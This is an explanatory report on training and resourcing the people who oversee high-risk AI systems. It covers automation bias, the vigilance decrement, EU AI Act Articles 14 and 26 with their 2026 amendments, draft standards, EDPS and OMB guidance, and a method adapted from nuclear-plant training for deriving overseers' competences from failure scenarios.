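# Training and Resourcing the People Who Oversee High-Risk AI Systems

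## What human oversight is and why it takes skill

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of watching an AI system in use and stepping in to prevent or reduce harm. It matters most for "high-risk" systems, whose errors can seriously damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for these systems. A radiologist who checks the bleeds that an AI tool marks on a brain scan is doing this work, as is a technician who watches whether a hiring tool's scores drift against one group of applicants.

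*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller definition, developed across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody must hold the post, with training and a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice mistakes is useful but is not providing oversight in this sense.

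Four parties have a part in the work:

- The **developer** builds and repairs the system.
- The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority and normally employs the people who watch it.
- The **task operator** does the underlying job with the system, such as reading scans or shortlisting applicants.
- The **overseer** monitors the system and intervenes.

One person often fills the last two roles, as the radiologist does, but in other settings different people fill them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while someone else monitors the conversation for signs of danger. The paper adds that an overseer may be an expert in the task, such as a doctor or judge, or may instead be trained to recognise AI failures without having that expertise. Combining the roles can create a conflict. *On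 the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. These duties conflict if correcting a score means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

### Layers of oversight and the loop inside them

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer has its own task, people and organisation, and often its own technology, such as software that warns of unusual outputs. An organisation can staff the task layer generously but put almost nothing into the oversight layer, and this is easy to miss when the same people work in both.

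Oversight usually needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs before those outputs do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the workflow or the staff's training. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. People in each layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they include the effects of each intervention in what they monitor next.

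Gaube and colleagues apply the loop to an AI tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability and can move urgent cases up the worklist. Suppose it marks a bleed where the patient has only a calcification, a calcium deposit that also looks bright on CT. Gaube and colleagues list calcifications among the features that can confuse such a tool.

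1. **Monitor.** The radiologist compares the highlighted region with the image itself, earlier scans and the patient's history, and doubts the finding.
2. **Assess the risk.** The radiologist weighs how likely the finding is to be false and what would follow from acting on it, such as unnecessary treatment.
3. **Decide.** The radiologist decides to override the tool.
4. **Intervene.** The radiologist corrects the report and files a note of the discrepancy.

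The radiologist's correction protects one patient, and the note prompts action in the systemic layer. Senior radiologists and safety staff review alert rates and clusters of overrides, perhaps weekly or monthly, and may find that calcifications repeatedly cause the same error. A governance committee can then limit the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected use and report the fault to the vendor. If the failures breach the terms of the tool's approval, regulators in the compliance layer can order retraining or restrict its use. Without the note, all of this depends on someone spotting the pattern in aggregate figures, while the tool continues to mistake calcifications for bleeds.

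### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats monitoring as signal detection, a model psychologists use for decisions made on uncertain evidence. The signal is a wrong output, which the overseer has to tell apart from sound ones. Each decision has one of four results.

| | Overseer rejects the output | Overseer accepts the output |
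|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

These terms describe the overseer's performance. This can be confusing in medicine, where the tool also has false positives. In the CT case, the tool produced a false positive, and the radiologist scored a hit by rejecting it.

An overseer's results depend on two separate things, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the overseer wants before rejecting an output. Psychologists commonly measure sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

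An invented example shows why the distinction matters. One overseer rejects 84 per cent of wrong outputs and 16 per cent of sound ones, while another rejects 98 per cent of wrong outputs and 50 per cent of sound ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, but the second rejects more readily. If each reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, the first catches about 17 errors and rejects about 157 sound outputs, while the second catches nearly all 20 errors and rejects 490 sound outputs. A third overseer who accepts everything is right 98 per cent of the time and prevents no harm, yet a manager who looks only at the share of correct decisions would rank that overseer first.

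### What has to be in place, and what training can add

Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for the two parts of oversight, monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must have the skill, willingness and authority to act, and a workable action must be available. The table sorts these preconditions by whether a training course could plausibly provide them.

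| Condition | Training can supply | Training cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Knowledge of where to look | Logs, confidence estimates, access to the underlying case |
| The overseer notices it | Practice in spotting signs of error | A clear display, time for each case, a manageable number of alerts |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Knowledge of how the system fails, feedback on past decisions | Agreed standards for what counts as an error, records of earlier faults |
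| Intervention is possible | Practice in overriding or stopping the system | A control that works, and works in time |
| Intervention is permitted | Knowledge of one's powers and of whom to call | The authority itself, and managers who accept the cost of its use |

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, and that training could in principle target all four. It could expose people to system errors, teach them to recognise their own inattention, or drill them in particular manoeuvres. That seems right, but training can't fix some of the failures they describe, such as broken stop buttons, workplaces that disregard the overseer's actions by default, and an override that is available for only a split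 second.

An overseer with the knowledge and authority to act may still fail to do so. In a simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors graded images and chose what to do next while they saw AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the image correctly, they still followed the estimate in 19.4 per cent of their management decisions. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right management in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. Testing only whether the trainees saw the problem would not have revealed the management errors they made after grading correctly.

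### Why capable people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

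Expertise helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and almost a third of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. A better tool would not necessarily make the overseer's job easier. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works reliably, people have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

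General distrust is not a good remedy for automation bias, since an overseer who ignores the system loses its benefits. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). Overseers need higher sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A stern warning about automation bias may only move their criterion, so that they reject more of both.

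Attention also fades when little happens. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, a decline over time in the detection of occasional signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces its study to 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that his experiments showed a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly.

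Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Some find a loss of sensitivity, while others find that people become more reluctant to report a signal or stop attending for stretches. These explanations are hard to separate, partly because false alarms are already close to zero in many experiments, so growing reluctance can show up only as fewer hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real but think sensitivity loss should not be dismissed altogether. They also warn against generalising too freely from laboratory tasks, which are more like watching a fleet of driverless vehicles than reading scans one after another, where every case demands a decision.

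In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that US investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for ineffective oversight of its drivers and for having no adequate means of dealing with complacency. Dobbe adopts safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs.

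### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the result and take over when it failed. She argued that taking over requires skill at the controls and the ability to diagnose a fault, and that automation removes the practice that maintains both. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong. They also need a current picture of the process, which someone who takes over suddenly lacks because it takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for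 the plant.

She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that using AI may erode the expertise overseers need.

Bainbridge also thought that the monitor's task could be impossible in principle, because a person would have no clear grounds for rejecting the decisions of a computer brought in because it decides better than people do. That may be true of a system that is better in every case, but many systems are better only on average. The radiologist who recognises a calcification needs only to know where the tool tends to fail and to have evidence it did not use, such as an earlier scan, even if the tool does better across a thousand scans. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where the overseer has no independent information and no time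 to think.

Her paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how fast skills fade. But one conclusion is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Training exposes overseers to errors they no longer see in daily work. Written knowledge preserves what earlier staff learned about running the system, and a shared record of known errors lets other radiologists and the developer learn about an error that one radiologist finds. Overseers also need working conditions that let them use this training and information when the system goes wrong, especially enough time, staff and authority.

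## What laws and standards require of overseers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it. These provisions place no duty on the employees who do the overseeing. A radiologist who misses one of the CT tool's errors may have to answer to the hospital or a professional regulator, but has not personally breached the Act.

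A company cannot avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose and area of use, not on human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

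### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) then lists what the overseers must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to:

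- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
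- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the CT tool, point (a) would plausibly mean telling the hospital that calcifications can look like bleeds. Point (c) would mean explaining what the displayed probability refers to, and point (d) would mean giving the radiologist a way to reject a marked region. The Act separately requires instructions for use that describe the oversight measures.

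All five points describe abilities of a person, but the duty falls on the company that supplies the system. That company can document a weakness clearly but may have no control over whether the hospital gives anyone time to read about it. Point (b) also requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual achieves this, even if the warning makes overseers more willing to doubt the system but no better at telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

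Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers double verification disproportionate. Authorities have obvious uses for the technology in these fields, so the protection depends heavily on what legislators decide.

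Under the Act's explanatory recitals, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the two verifications may be enough. Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, though a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match may check it less carefully.

### Article 26(2): what the deployer must supply

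The deployer's duty is a single sentence. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these four terms, which leaves a manager with several open questions:

- **Competence.** Must the overseer be an expert in the task, or is skill in recognising AI failures enough? The recitals mention an adequate level of AI literacy but name no qualification.
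- **Training.** The Act prescribes no content, length, refresher interval or examination.
- **Authority.** Article 14(4) covers the ability to override an output or stop the system. Neither article settles whether one radiologist may switch the tool off for a whole department.
- **Support.** The word could naturally include time, colleagues and technical help, but the Act sets no limit on cases per hour and no minimum number of staff.

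The word "necessary" ties each of these requirements to the job, so overseeing a tool that flags ten cases a day requires less than overseeing one that flags a thousand. A deployer therefore has to work out its own standard and should be ready to explain it. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. This most naturally means that a deployer may choose how to staff those measures but may not leave them unstaffed. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

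Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, report certain risks and incidents, and suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. It assigns these duties to the organisation without specifying who within it must act, so the deployer must decide that when it creates the overseer's post.

### The 2026 amendments and the new dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

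The starting date now depends on the kind of system and on when its model first reached the market.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and access to essential public services | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under the EU product laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Either kind, if the model was already on the market or in service before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
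| Earlier models intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

The third row could exempt many overseers' employers. Under the recitals, the exemption applies to a type and model, and depends on when the first unit reached the market. A private clinic could therefore buy a CT tool in 2029 and owe no duty under Article 26(2) if the same model was on sale before August 2028 and its design has not changed significantly. Developers often update AI tools, so the exemption's reach will depend heavily on what counts as a significant change.

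The amending regulation keeps the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changes their scope. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equivalent or better protection. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a provider might be excused from some of the Act's design rules while a hospital using the device keeps its full duty to assign competent people to oversee it.

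The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which covers products regulated mostly under their own legislation. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and a few other named articles, but not Article 26. A factory that uses a press with an AI safety component may therefore have a machine designed for oversight but no specific duty under the Act to train the person overseeing it. General workplace-safety law still applies.

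Official guidance may eventually fill some of the gaps in Article 26(2). The amended Act now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no date for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. Such guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

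### The softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. AI literacy means, roughly, the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

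Under the new text, they "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of those other operators. They must still take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the system will be used. Under an added provision, they do not have to guarantee that any one person reaches a particular level. White & Case still describe the aim as a sufficient level of literacy, although the adopted article no longer contains that phrase.

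According to the recitals, stringent obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular. That concern is reasonable for a rule that covers every office with a chatbot, but weaker for someone who oversees a diagnostic tool. The amendment does not weaken Article 26(2), which will require the "necessary" competence and training whatever Article 4 permits. Until December 2027, however, Article 4 is the only one of these three provisions that applies. An employer can comply by offering a sensible course, even if some overseers finish it unable to recognise an error.

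### The draft standard prEN 18229-3

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the Act's general requirements more concrete. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a harmonised standard, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3.

The German standards institute, DIN, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and set a public enquiry period that ended on 7 October 2026. The text remains a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers to an earlier plan in which Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. Oversight now has its own draft part. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human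 oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

The full text of prEN 18229-3 is for sale, but its table of contents is public and shows which subjects it covers:

- **Automation bias.** Clause 5.5.1 concerns awareness of it and clause 5.5.2 testing for it. Testing would go further than the wording of Article 14(4)(b), but the two clauses together take up less than a page.
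- **Training material.** Clause 5.6.2 covers material for "designated persons", within a part on interpreting outputs.
- **Reviewer competence.** Clause 5.8.5 sets competency requirements for manual reviewers. It belongs to the part on remote biometric identification, and no other heading mentions competency.
- **Infeasible intervention.** Clause 5.2.4 deals with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Neighbouring clauses cover the time available to react, and overload and conflict.

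The contents also divide oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. This division is useful when designing an oversight role because the three make different demands on attention. Reviewing last week's decisions, for example, does not require the sustained vigilance that watching a live feed does.

It is not clear from these headings how many test cases a provider would need, what result would be acceptable, or what a reviewer would have to know. Even the final standard may help deployers only indirectly, because DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A hospital could ask its supplier for automation-bias test results and training material, but would still have to decide for itself whether its radiologists are competent.

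### More detailed advice from the EU's data protection supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives much more practical detail in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which sets out minimum content for training. Overseers should learn how the system works and what its limits are, and see a sample of its failures with instructions for responding to at least the most common ones. They should know the procedures they must follow and the tools for taking back control. They also need to know the purpose of their task, including whether a missed problem or a false alarm does more harm, and they need criteria for judging cases that have no objectively correct answer.

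Much of the report concerns conditions that training cannot create. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The case shows why a deployer should not treat formal authority in a job description as proof that it has met Article 26(2).

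The EDPS also describes experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one without that aim, and employees tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Technical knowledge of the system would not necessarily have changed that.

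In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment form, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The form suggests what each of the terms that Article 26(2) leaves open could mean. For competence, an institution can check whether it keeps an up-to-date competency matrix for each role and periodically tests operators' decisions without the system's help. For training, it can check whether it has mandatory induction and scenario exercises based on known failures. Authority includes the power to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Support includes a maximum workload per shift and rest periods after demanding decisions.

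The checklist also calls for simulating anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond, provided that the exercise doesn't harm their performance or the people affected by decisions. When the system changes, the institution should reconsider its oversight procedure, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

Most of these items have no threshold, so an institution with a quota of 500 cases per shift can tick the same box as one with a quota of 50. Another item asks that operators do no other tasks while they oversee, which is hard to apply to a radiologist who reads scans and checks the tool at the same time. The EDPS presents the form as an aid to reflection and improvement, not a formal compliance assessment, and the 2025 report disclaims any legal interpretation. EU institutions still have good reason to take both seriously, because the EDPS supervises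 their AI systems under the AI Act.

### Two more specific regimes

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. One practice requires adequate training and assessment for operators, so that they can interpret the system's output, act on it and manage the risks. Another requires suitable human oversight and accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

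M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to put its minimum practices in place. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum lists both training and assessment, while Article 26(2) does not mention assessment. However, it sets no common test or pass mark. OMB memoranda can be short-lived, and this one replaced a predecessor that was about a year old. Agencies can check OMB's current list to confirm that M-25-21 is still in force.

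Germany's rules on driverless vehicles are narrower still and much more exact about who may supervise them. The 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act created the "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The vehicle must send the supervisor the data needed to judge a proposed manoeuvre, and must be able to reach a minimal-risk state on its own, such as by stopping in a safe place. The supervisor therefore does not have to watch the road continuously and take control within a second, as the test driver in Tempe was supposed to.

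A 2022 ordinance, as issued, required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as automotive or electrical engineering. They also needed training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. The Road Traffic Act obliges manufacturers to offer that training, which must cover how the vehicle works and how to do the supervisor's job. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's duties.

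This approach gives an inspector something definite to check, but the documents are only indirect evidence of skill. A degree shows technical background but does not measure how often its holder would approve an unsafe manoeuvre. Requiring one also shrinks the pool of candidates, perhaps excluding experienced bus drivers or traffic controllers who might judge a blocked junction well. The law can be this specific because it covers one kind of machine and a short list of tasks. The AI Act must cover hiring, medicine and border control in the same sentence, which helps explain why it relies on the word "necessary".

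The table compares what each rule or document demands.

| Rule or document | Force | Training | Proof of competence | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Measures to support AI literacy | None, and no guaranteed level | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Required of the two people who verify biometric matches | No form of proof specified | A system that people can understand, override and stop; two verifiers for some biometric matches |
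| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Required, content undefined | Competence required, no form of proof specified | Authority and support, with no amounts |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft | Clause on training material | Clause on competency of biometric reviewers | Clauses on reaction time and overload |
| EDPS report, 2025 | Advice | Minimum content listed | Expertise and regular external audits recommended | Sufficient time, good working conditions and freedom to override |
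| EDPS checklist, 2026 | Self-assessment | Induction and scenario exercises | Competency matrix, tests without the system, simulated anomalies | Workload quota, rest periods, power to halt the system |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies unless replaced | Required | Assessment required, no common pass mark | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| German technical-supervisor rules | Binding for driverless vehicles | Manufacturer's training | Technical qualification and driving licence | Vehicle data and a remote means of deactivation |

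## Deciding what an overseer must know and be able to do

The EU AI Act leaves each deployer to decide what competence its overseers need. The overseers of a bleed detector and a hiring tool face different errors and have different powers, so a common syllabus can cover only part of either job. A better starting point is a list of the ways the particular system could fail. A deployer can then combine the method US nuclear plants have long used to derive training from a job with Gaube and colleagues' template for describing the oversight of an AI system.

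### How nuclear plants derive training from the job

In February 1984 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a training rule for people who work at civilian nuclear plants. They proposed a "systems approach to training" based on one that the Department of Defense already used. Utilities would determine what their jobs required, and the NRC would judge whether the resulting programmes were appropriate and effective. By the NRC's own account, the staff chose this approach instead of specifying the education, experience and training that employees needed. The industry protested, but the Commission issued a final training rule in 1993. The NRC now requires applicants for an operating licence to have such a programme in place 18 months before they load fuel, so they must work out what the jobs require well before anyone runs the plant.

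The definition in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, has five elements:

1. Analyse systematically the jobs that people will do.
2. Derive learning objectives from that analysis, describing how people should perform after training.
3. Design and deliver the training on the basis of those objectives.
4. Check during training whether trainees have mastered the objectives.
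5. Evaluate and revise the training according to how trained people perform at work.

The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a non-binding draft of July 2026 for the staff who review these programmes, explains the steps in detail. The first is to check whether training is the right remedy, since poor performance may come from faulty equipment, inadequate procedures or staff attitudes. Workers, supervisors, subject experts and training staff then list the tasks in the job. Each task should have one verb, one object, a definite beginning and end, and an observable result. The NRC advises against copying the list from an earlier reactor design, because it may include tasks that do not exist at the new plant. A hospital that changes its AI supplier has a further reason to write a new list, because the old one will omit failures specific to the new tool.

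This format suits physical actions, such as starting a pump, better than it suits supervision. The NRC recognises that a traditional task list for a highly automated plant would leave out much of what operators need to know. It recommends analysing their mental work as well, and suggests tasks such as monitoring an automatic system or interpreting its output. Most of an AI overseer's work is like this, but "monitor the tool" is too broad to teach or test. Failure scenarios break it into smaller tasks, such as noticing that the tool has missed a small bleed.

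### From failure scenarios to a list of competences

The template helps a deployer collect the scenarios. The person completing it first describes the task, the AI system and its known limitations, the people and the organisation. The next step is to record, for each relevant layer of oversight, the overseers' abilities, authority and responsibilities, what signals the overseers receive and how often they check them, how they decide, and what they can do.

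Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, because each of two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. Members of the research team completed these examples, so the examples show that knowledgeable people can use the template but do not test whether it improves oversight.

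Some of the template's entries are also too general to examine anyone on. The head-CT example lists the "ability to recognise AI failure modes" among the radiologist's competences, without saying which failures or how reliably. The nuclear method can make such an entry testable. A combined procedure has seven steps, with one row of the competence list for each scenario:

1. List the failure scenarios, using the supplier's documentation, past incidents and planned changes to equipment or workflow. Include failures of the oversight itself, such as a dashboard that shows old data.
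2. Name the cue that an overseer could see, and where it would appear.
3. Estimate the time between the cue and the harm.
4. State the decision the overseer faces, such as whether to override one output or suspend the system.
5. State the permission that the decision requires, and who can give it.
6. List the knowledge and skill that someone needs to get from the cue to the right action.
7. Write a training objective and a test that matches it.

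If an entry in steps 2 to 5 is blank or unrealistic, the overseer usually lacks something that training cannot supply, such as enough time or the authority to act, so the deployer has to change the system or the job instead.

Recruiters often lack the cues that would alert them to an AI tool's mistakes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that extract information from CVs, compare it with the job description, score the applicants and produce a shortlist. Extraction is difficult because CVs vary so much in layout and wording. Recruiters who see only the shortlist have no sign that a good applicant is missing. They could notice a lost qualification if they also saw each CV beside the extracted version.

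The developer may be unable to fill the gap if it built the tool on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, warn that such developers may not get the technical information they need from the model's supplier, and that deployers may then struggle to oversee the tool. A deployer should ask the tool's supplier about each blank entry. If the supplier cannot answer, the deployer has a reason to restrict the tool's use or add an independent check.

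#### Choosing what to train

Employers can't train people for every row, so they have to set priorities. The NRC gives an example scheme that scores each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency. Staff then decide whether it needs no formal training, initial training only, or initial and continuing training. They can also set aside specialised tasks for a later course.

For AI oversight, importance and difficulty should determine whether a failure needs training, and frequency should help determine how often people repeat that training. Simply adding the three scores could rank a serious failure below a routine nuisance, because a failure that happens less than once a year scores 1 for frequency. That rarity is a good reason to train for the failure, as Bainbridge's argument about practice implies.

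The list also needs a row for failures that nobody foresaw. The cue is an output that conflicts with the other evidence in a way that no listed failure explains. The overseer has to set the output aside, preserve the case and tell someone who can investigate. Without this row, training could encourage people to look only for the errors on the list.

More than one person should write the list. For complex jobs, the NRC considers a list written by one person generally insufficient, even when that person is an expert. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers to their template required people who knew the task, the technology, and AI governance and ethics.

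#### Writing objectives and tests that match

A learning objective in the NRC's guidance has three parts: an action, the conditions under which the trainee performs it, and a standard. In one example, a plant running at full power begins to lose coolant. The trainee must start the safety injection system according to the emergency procedure and within a stated number of minutes.

The test must require the action stated in the objective, under matching conditions. If the objective is to control a flow of water by hand, an examiner has to watch the trainee control it, since setting up or monitoring the controls is a different task. An AI overseer whose objective is to suspend a tool should have to suspend it in a simulation, because a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the suspension policy would not show that the overseer can find the control. Each trainee takes the test individually,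 against criteria that different examiners can apply consistently.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Dividing the knowledge in step 6 into four kinds helps because they come from different sources and go out of date at different rates. The table applies them to the CT tool and to Gaube and colleagues' example of a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews.

| Kind of knowledge | Head-CT tool | Interview-scoring tool |
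|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Recognise a small bleed on a scan | Judge whether an applicant's answers fit the job |
| This system's behaviour | Know that calcifications and patient movement can mislead the tool | Know that poor audio can lower scores, with a greater risk for applicants whose first language is not English |
| General AI knowledge | Know that a tool may do worse on images unlike those in its training data | Know that good average accuracy can hide errors in one group |
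| Intervention and escalation | Override the finding, log the error and alert the person responsible for the tool | Ignore the score, assess the interview independently and report the fault |

Domain knowledge usually takes longest to acquire, but a hospital can make it a condition of appointment. The NRC allows a training programme to assume this knowledge if the organisation defines it as an entry requirement. Knowledge of the system's behaviour has to come from the supplier and local experience, and an update can immediately make it wrong. General AI knowledge transfers between systems and changes more slowly. Knowing how to intervene depends on local details, such as which control disables the tool and who answers the telephone at night. A radiologist who moves to another hospital with the same tool may need to relearn only these details.

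### Domain experts, technical staff or a team

An employer can appoint domain experts and teach them the system, appoint technical staff and teach them the domain, or divide the work within a team. Domain experts are the obvious choice for judging individual outputs, because they already have the knowledge that takes longest to teach. But they may not know how to oversee a system that does their old job.

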